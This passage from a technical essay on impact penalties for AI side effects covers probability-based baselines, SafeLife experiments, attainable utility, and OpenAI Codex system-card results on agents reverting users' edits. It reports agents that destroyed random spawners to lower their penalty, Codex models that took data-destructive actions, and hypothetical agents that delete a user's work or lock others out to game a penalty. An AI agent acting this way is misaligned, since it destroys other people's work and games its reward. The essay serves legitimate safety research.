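By that standard, the same breakfast has a low impact if the AI can't tell how the voter will react and a high impact if it can. This seems reasonable, since an AI that can foresee the result could choose the breakfast to choose the winner. But a strong predictor would have to count a great many ordinary choices as high-impact, including ones it makes for innocent reasons.

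### Coarser descriptions of the world

One remedy is to describe the world less precisely. Armstrong and Levinstein divide possible worlds into cells, and two worlds in the same cell count as identical. For example, a description that leaves out the positions of atoms ignores whether the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise be, a difference that matters little.

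Lindner and colleagues see two problems with using a coarser description of the world. The environment remains just as chaotic, and the chaos can affect coarse variables too, such as whether it rains in a city. An advanced agent may also benefit from changing its own description of the world to predict better, and the designer would then no longer control how fine that description is.

Coarse variables can also hide the side effects that the penalty is supposed to prevent. A count of broken vases across a whole city would barely change if the robot knocked one over. The number of storms in a year would stay the same if an agent moved them from the sea to the coast. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the deviation measure has to distinguish an unimportant change in the weather from a hurricane, which requires some judgment of value.

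The formula for combining the variables also matters. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty is the largest change in the probability of any single cell. With 100 independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to turn out either way, there are $2^{100}$ cells, each with a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. If an AI forces one variable to be "yes", no cell's probability changes by more than that. Forcing 50 variables gives a penalty of about $9 \times 10^{-16}$. The penalty becomes noticeable only when the AI controls nearly all the variables, though they are meant to detect its influence before it makes sweeping changes. Adding up the changes over all cells would work better, since forcing a single variable shifts half of the total probability. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of their formula could work.

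### Comparing probabilities instead of single histories

The other remedy keeps the description and changes what the penalty compares. Lindner and colleagues adopt Armstrong and Levinstein's use of probabilities and propose comparing $p(s_t \mid A)$, the probability of each state given the agent's actions $A$, with $p(s_t \mid B)$, the probability given the actions $B$ that the baseline policy prescribes. The penalty is some measure of the difference between the two distributions. Both distributions average over all disturbances that don't come from the agent, so a storm that is equally likely either way cancels out.

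This approach compares two averages, whereas the first calculation compared a single real outcome with an averaged baseline. The table applies the idea to the vase, using truncated penalties that count only how far the chance of a broken vase rises above 10 percent.

| What the agent does | Chance of a broken vase | Penalty, comparing probabilities | Average penalty, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|
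| Nothing | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Moves, which changes whether the person stumbles | 10% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Keeps the person out | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase | 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Keeps the person out and breaks the vase one time in ten | 10% | 0 | 0.09 |

The agent gains nothing by keeping the person out, and it can move in a chaotic room without a penalty. Ordinary data is enough to estimate how often vases break under each policy, so no seed or assumption about hidden variables is needed.

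In the last row, the method misses that an agent protecting the vase from the person can break it equally often itself without changing the overall probability. If walking through the vase sometimes saves time, the agent has a reason to keep people out, because each accident it prevents lets it cause one itself. Comparing outcomes under a shared seed detects this exchange because it tracks what happens to the vase in each individual case.

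The probabilities must also describe what the actions cause. Suppose the agent sweeps the floor only after a vase has broken. The vase is broken on 100 percent of the days when it sweeps, against 10 percent under the baseline, so a penalty based on these frequencies would be 0.9 even though the agent didn't break the vase. Yang and colleagues give conditions under which the observed frequencies equal the causal effect, mainly that the agent's records include everything that influenced its choice. Here, the records would have to include the fact that the vase was already broken. Armstrong and Levinstein use plain conditional probabilities for simplicity but note that a causal version may be preferable.

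In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no implementation of this penalty. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) had already compared distributions of outcomes, but it did so to score side effects at the end of an episode, and it warns that this takes a lot of computation.

Another problem is that the agent's estimates change as it observes events. If it sees the person trip on the carpet, the chance that the vase will break might rise from 10 to 80 percent. If the baseline stays at 10 percent, standing still now has a penalty of 0.7, so the agent has a reason to catch her or the vase. The designer can avoid this by updating the baseline to 80 percent too, but that is correct only if the person would also have tripped without the agent in the room. Determining this requires the causal model that comparing probabilities was supposed to make unnecessary.

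## Does the problem appear in larger environments and in language-model agents?

The boards in the sushi and pallet experiments were tiny and had no randomness. SafeLife, a test environment that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI published in 2019, has much larger levels, some of which change at random. Some agents trained there with a starting-state penalty learned to destroy whatever was causing the random changes. There is less evidence of the problem in language-model agents, which now work in real software alongside people.

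### How SafeLife scores side effects

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid, adding and removing living cells. It earns three points for each new cell in a marked goal area and one point for each red cell it removes, then heads for an exit. Green cells are worth no points but are often in the way. Some levels also contain spawners, which create yellow cells at random.

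Wainwright and Eckersley wanted a score that would not penalize the agent for changes that happen anyway. At the end of an episode, the simulator runs a copy of the starting level for the same number of steps without the agent's actions. Because any single state of a random level depends partly on chance, the simulator then averages the next 1,000 states to find how often each square contains each type of cell. It does the same for the real level, starting from when the agent finished. The score is the total change needed to turn one average into the other. Moving a cell one square counts as about 0.2, moving it five squares as about 0.76, and adding or removing a cell as 1.

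This method implements the idea of comparing probabilities instead of single histories. If the agent walks through a random yellow pattern that soon grows back, the two averages barely differ. They never match exactly, because even two runs without any action by the agent differ by about 10 percent of the average number of random cells. Halving this error would require averaging over four times as many states.

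Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to satisfy the test. They also consider a full simulation of the environment inappropriate for training, so a training penalty needs a reference that takes less computation.

### Agents that destroyed the spawners

The simplest reference is the starting state, which Wainwright and Eckersley used in a penalty. The agent lost $\lambda$ points whenever a cell changed from its starting value and got them back if it restored the cell. Goal cells and the agent's own cell did not count. In levels without spawners, the penalty helped a little. When the task was to remove red cells, $\lambda = 1$ lowered damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19 of the possible maximum, while the share of the task completed fell from 0.76 to 0.70.

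The table shows the same task in levels with spawners. The damage scores are again fractions of the maximum, averaged over 100 levels that each agent played ten times.

| $\lambda$ | Share of task completed | Steps per episode | Damage to green cells | Damage to yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
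| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

A yellow score of about 0.1 reflects only the error of the comparison, so the agent without a penalty left the yellow patterns alone. The agent with $\lambda = 0.5$ destroyed almost all of them. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them fill an empty region.

Suppose a spawner would fill a hypothetical 20 squares. The agent's penalty is $20\lambda$ if it lets the spawner run and $\lambda$, for the one changed cell, if it destroys the spawner, so destroying it is better at any positive $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this lowers the penalty by 9.5 points, nearly as much as the agent would earn by removing ten red cells.

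The penalty also affected how long agents stayed in a level. In training, a new level began as soon as the agent left the previous one, and the spawners in the new level soon caused a large penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley report that this discouraged agents from starting new episodes. The agent with $\lambda = 0.5$ completed almost as much of its task as the agent without a penalty, but it usually stayed until the simulator ended the episode at around 1,000 steps.

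On the other task, creating cells in goal areas, agents received the same penalty but mostly ignored the spawners. Their yellow score stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 up to $\lambda = 1$ and rose to 0.27 at $\lambda = 1.5$. The results probably differ because agents on the removal task learn to remove cells, which makes them more likely to discover that removing spawners increases their reward. In a large environment, an agent may never find the behaviour that its reward favours, so a lack of interference is only weak evidence that the reward is sound.

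### Attainable utility without a simulator

In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility in SafeLife, where they put the number of possible states in the billions. They kept the stepwise penalty on the gap between $Q(s,a)$ and $Q(s,\varnothing)$, which measure how well the agent could pursue an auxiliary goal after its action and after the noop. A neural network estimates both $Q$ values, so the agent needs no simulation of what would happen without it. Training had three stages:

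1. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a second network learned to compress the view of the board into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal.
2. Over a million steps, the $Q$ network learned how well the agent could pursue this goal.
3. The agent trained on its task for 3.9 million steps while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

This form of the penalty suits random environments, which the proof for the future-task reward does not cover. Each $Q$ value averages over future random events, so the agent isn't penalized for unlucky spawns. The penalty for the noop is also exactly zero even if the network's estimates are poor, so there is no interference incentive, as in the deterministic case.

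Turner and colleagues compared this agent with one that had no penalty and one with a starting-state penalty on changed cells.

| Levels | Attainable utility: side effects, relative to no penalty | Starting-state penalty, compared with attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, no spawners, easy | 28% | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Creating cells, no spawners, more green cells | 63% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
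| Removing cells, no spawners | About 75% | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Creating cells, with spawners | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

The agent with the starting-state penalty wandered erratically in levels with spawners, though a designer who looked only at side effects in the first three rows might have chosen that penalty. The attainable utility agent collected 11 percent more reward than the agent without a penalty, in episodes two thirds as long. Turner and colleagues suspect that their penalty happened to guide learning as well as prevent damage.

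The starting-state penalty also treats every changed cell alike, even one the agent could easily restore. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move between two states in either direction with certainty in at most $k$ steps, the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most a fraction $1-\gamma^k$ of its maximum. With the discount $\gamma = 0.97$ used in training, a move that takes five steps to reverse can change that value by at most about 14 percent of the maximum. An agent penalized for changes in value could therefore push crates around and receive only a small penalty.

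These results show that attainable utility can work in random levels, but they don't directly show that the agent left the spawners alone, because the side-effect score counts only green cells. Only one of the four tasks included spawners, and the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. In a separate test on the easiest levels, the agents stopped moving when the penalty strength $\lambda$ was too high.

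### Agents that operate software

A language-model agent acts by sending commands to programs, such as a mail client or a file system. Evaluators often check its work by inspecting the state it leaves behind. AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail and Venmo, stores the data of about 100 fictional users in 101 database tables. According to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small language models as agents, AppWorld tests the final database state against several assertions written by hand for each task.

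Each handwritten assertion detects only the damage its author thought of, so the list of assertions is again open-ended. A broader check would require every record unrelated to the task to match its starting state. This comparison is harmless as long as nobody else changes the data.

Suppose other people change a shared database once every ten minutes on average, at random times, and the agent's task takes five minutes. With this broader check, an agent that leaves other people alone passes only when nobody changes anything, which happens in $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61 percent, of runs. An agent that locks everyone else out always passes. Using the check to grade a finished agent is therefore unfair, and using it as a training reward gives the agent an interference incentive.

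Some newer test environments do change while the agent works. *ARE* (2025) describes a platform for building such environments, where events follow a clock that runs independently of the agent. *Gaia2* (2026) presents a benchmark built on this platform. The clock keeps running while the language model reasons, so the situation may change before a slow agent acts. A scenario's designer specifies the initial state and a graph of events, including the user's request and what happens later.

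In a scripted world, the initial inaction baseline would take little computation. A developer could run the same events without the agent and compare the final state with the one reached when the agent acts. If events respond to the agent, the developer would also need a rule for what happens in its absence.

### Coding agents and other people's edits

In everyday use, the closest equivalent of the diner's meal is probably a user's edits to files that a coding agent is also working on. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can run in an isolated cloud container, where little changes unless the agent changes it, or on the user's own computer, where the user may edit the same files.

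OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across a user's edits. To counter this, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for not reverting them. OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI added an instruction in the command-line tool to clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding.

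OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduces a harder case: after working for a long time, a model must revert its own changes while leaving the user's alone. OpenAI trained the model on this as well. The table combines these scores with later ones from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026). Higher scores are better.

| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
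|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The models have improved, but scores on the simpler test predict scores on the harder one poorly. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on avoiding destructive actions and close to zero on both measures of reversion. The cards don't include margins of error or numbers of test cases, so small differences, such as 0.75 against 0.76, mean little. OpenAI has released newer models since April, and its card for GPT-5.6 still includes a section on accidental data-destructive actions.

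The starting-state baseline and the initial inaction baseline can differ when a coding agent undoes its work. Running `git reset --hard` returns tracked files to the last commit, which is the starting state, and discards the user's uncommitted edits along with the agent's. A correct reversion leaves the files as they would be if the user had worked alone. This matches the initial inaction baseline as long as the user would have made the same edits without the agent. To revert correctly, the agent has to track who made each change, because comparing two snapshots of the files doesn't show that.

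None of this shows that the models had an interference incentive, because the cards describe no impact penalty and don't explain why the models reverted users' edits. A model might mistake an unfamiliar edit for its own error, or remove it because it breaks a test the model is trying to pass.

However, a penalty could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a developer wanted small changes and penalized a coding agent for every line that differed from the starting version. If the agent changed 20 lines and the user meanwhile added 30, the agent could reduce its penalty from 50 lines to 20 by deleting the user's work. The cards mention no such penalty, and neither they nor the papers on agent benchmarks contain direct evidence that an impact penalty has made a language-model agent interfere. The direct evidence of such interference comes from SafeLife and the smaller gridworlds.

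### What doing nothing means for a running service

Researchers writing about AI safety in the language-model era still draw on impact penalties. For example, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which formally studies agents that accept correction from people, cites the work on attainable utility preservation. To apply such a penalty to a deployed agent, developers would first have to define the noop (the action of doing nothing), and Turner and colleagues point out that some environments don't have one.

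Even where a noop exists, taking it can have different effects from the agent being absent. In SafeLife, cells next to the agent cannot come to life or die, so an agent that stands still freezes the eight cells around it.

The empty output mentioned earlier could serve as a language model's noop, but on a platform where the clock keeps running, the noop also needs a duration. Suppose a colleague deletes a draft during the 40 seconds an agent spends choosing and carrying out an action. If the noop is treated as instantaneous, the baseline is the state before the action, where the draft still exists. The agent is then penalized for the deletion, so it would gain by locking the draft. Comparing with the state before the action also brought back the sushi problem earlier. The noop therefore has to last as long as the action it replaces.

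A service that runs continuously raises a further difficulty, because "doing nothing" could mean several things. For example, an agent might filter a company's email. One day, 1,000 genuine messages and 300 spam messages arrive. The agent deletes all the spam and, by mistake, 5 genuine messages. The penalty is the number of messages that staff would have received by default but did not.

| Default | Messages staff would receive | Penalty |
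|---|---|---|
| The agent gives no output, and all mail waits in a queue | 0 | 0 |
| The agent is off, and the server delivers everything | 1,300 | 305 |
| The previous version of the filter runs, and deletes the spam and 2 of the same 5 genuine messages | 998 | 3 |
| A person sorts the mail without mistakes | 1,000 | 5 |

The first default hides the mistakes, just as a car crash hid the spilled coffee. The second counts them, but it also penalizes the agent for doing its job, so the task reward has to outweigh a penalty on 300 spam messages. The last default gives the right number, but someone must already know which messages are genuine. The previous version is the most practical choice, since the company already has it and can run it on the same mail. As with a simple trained policy, though, the penalty leaves out any mistakes the previous version would also make.
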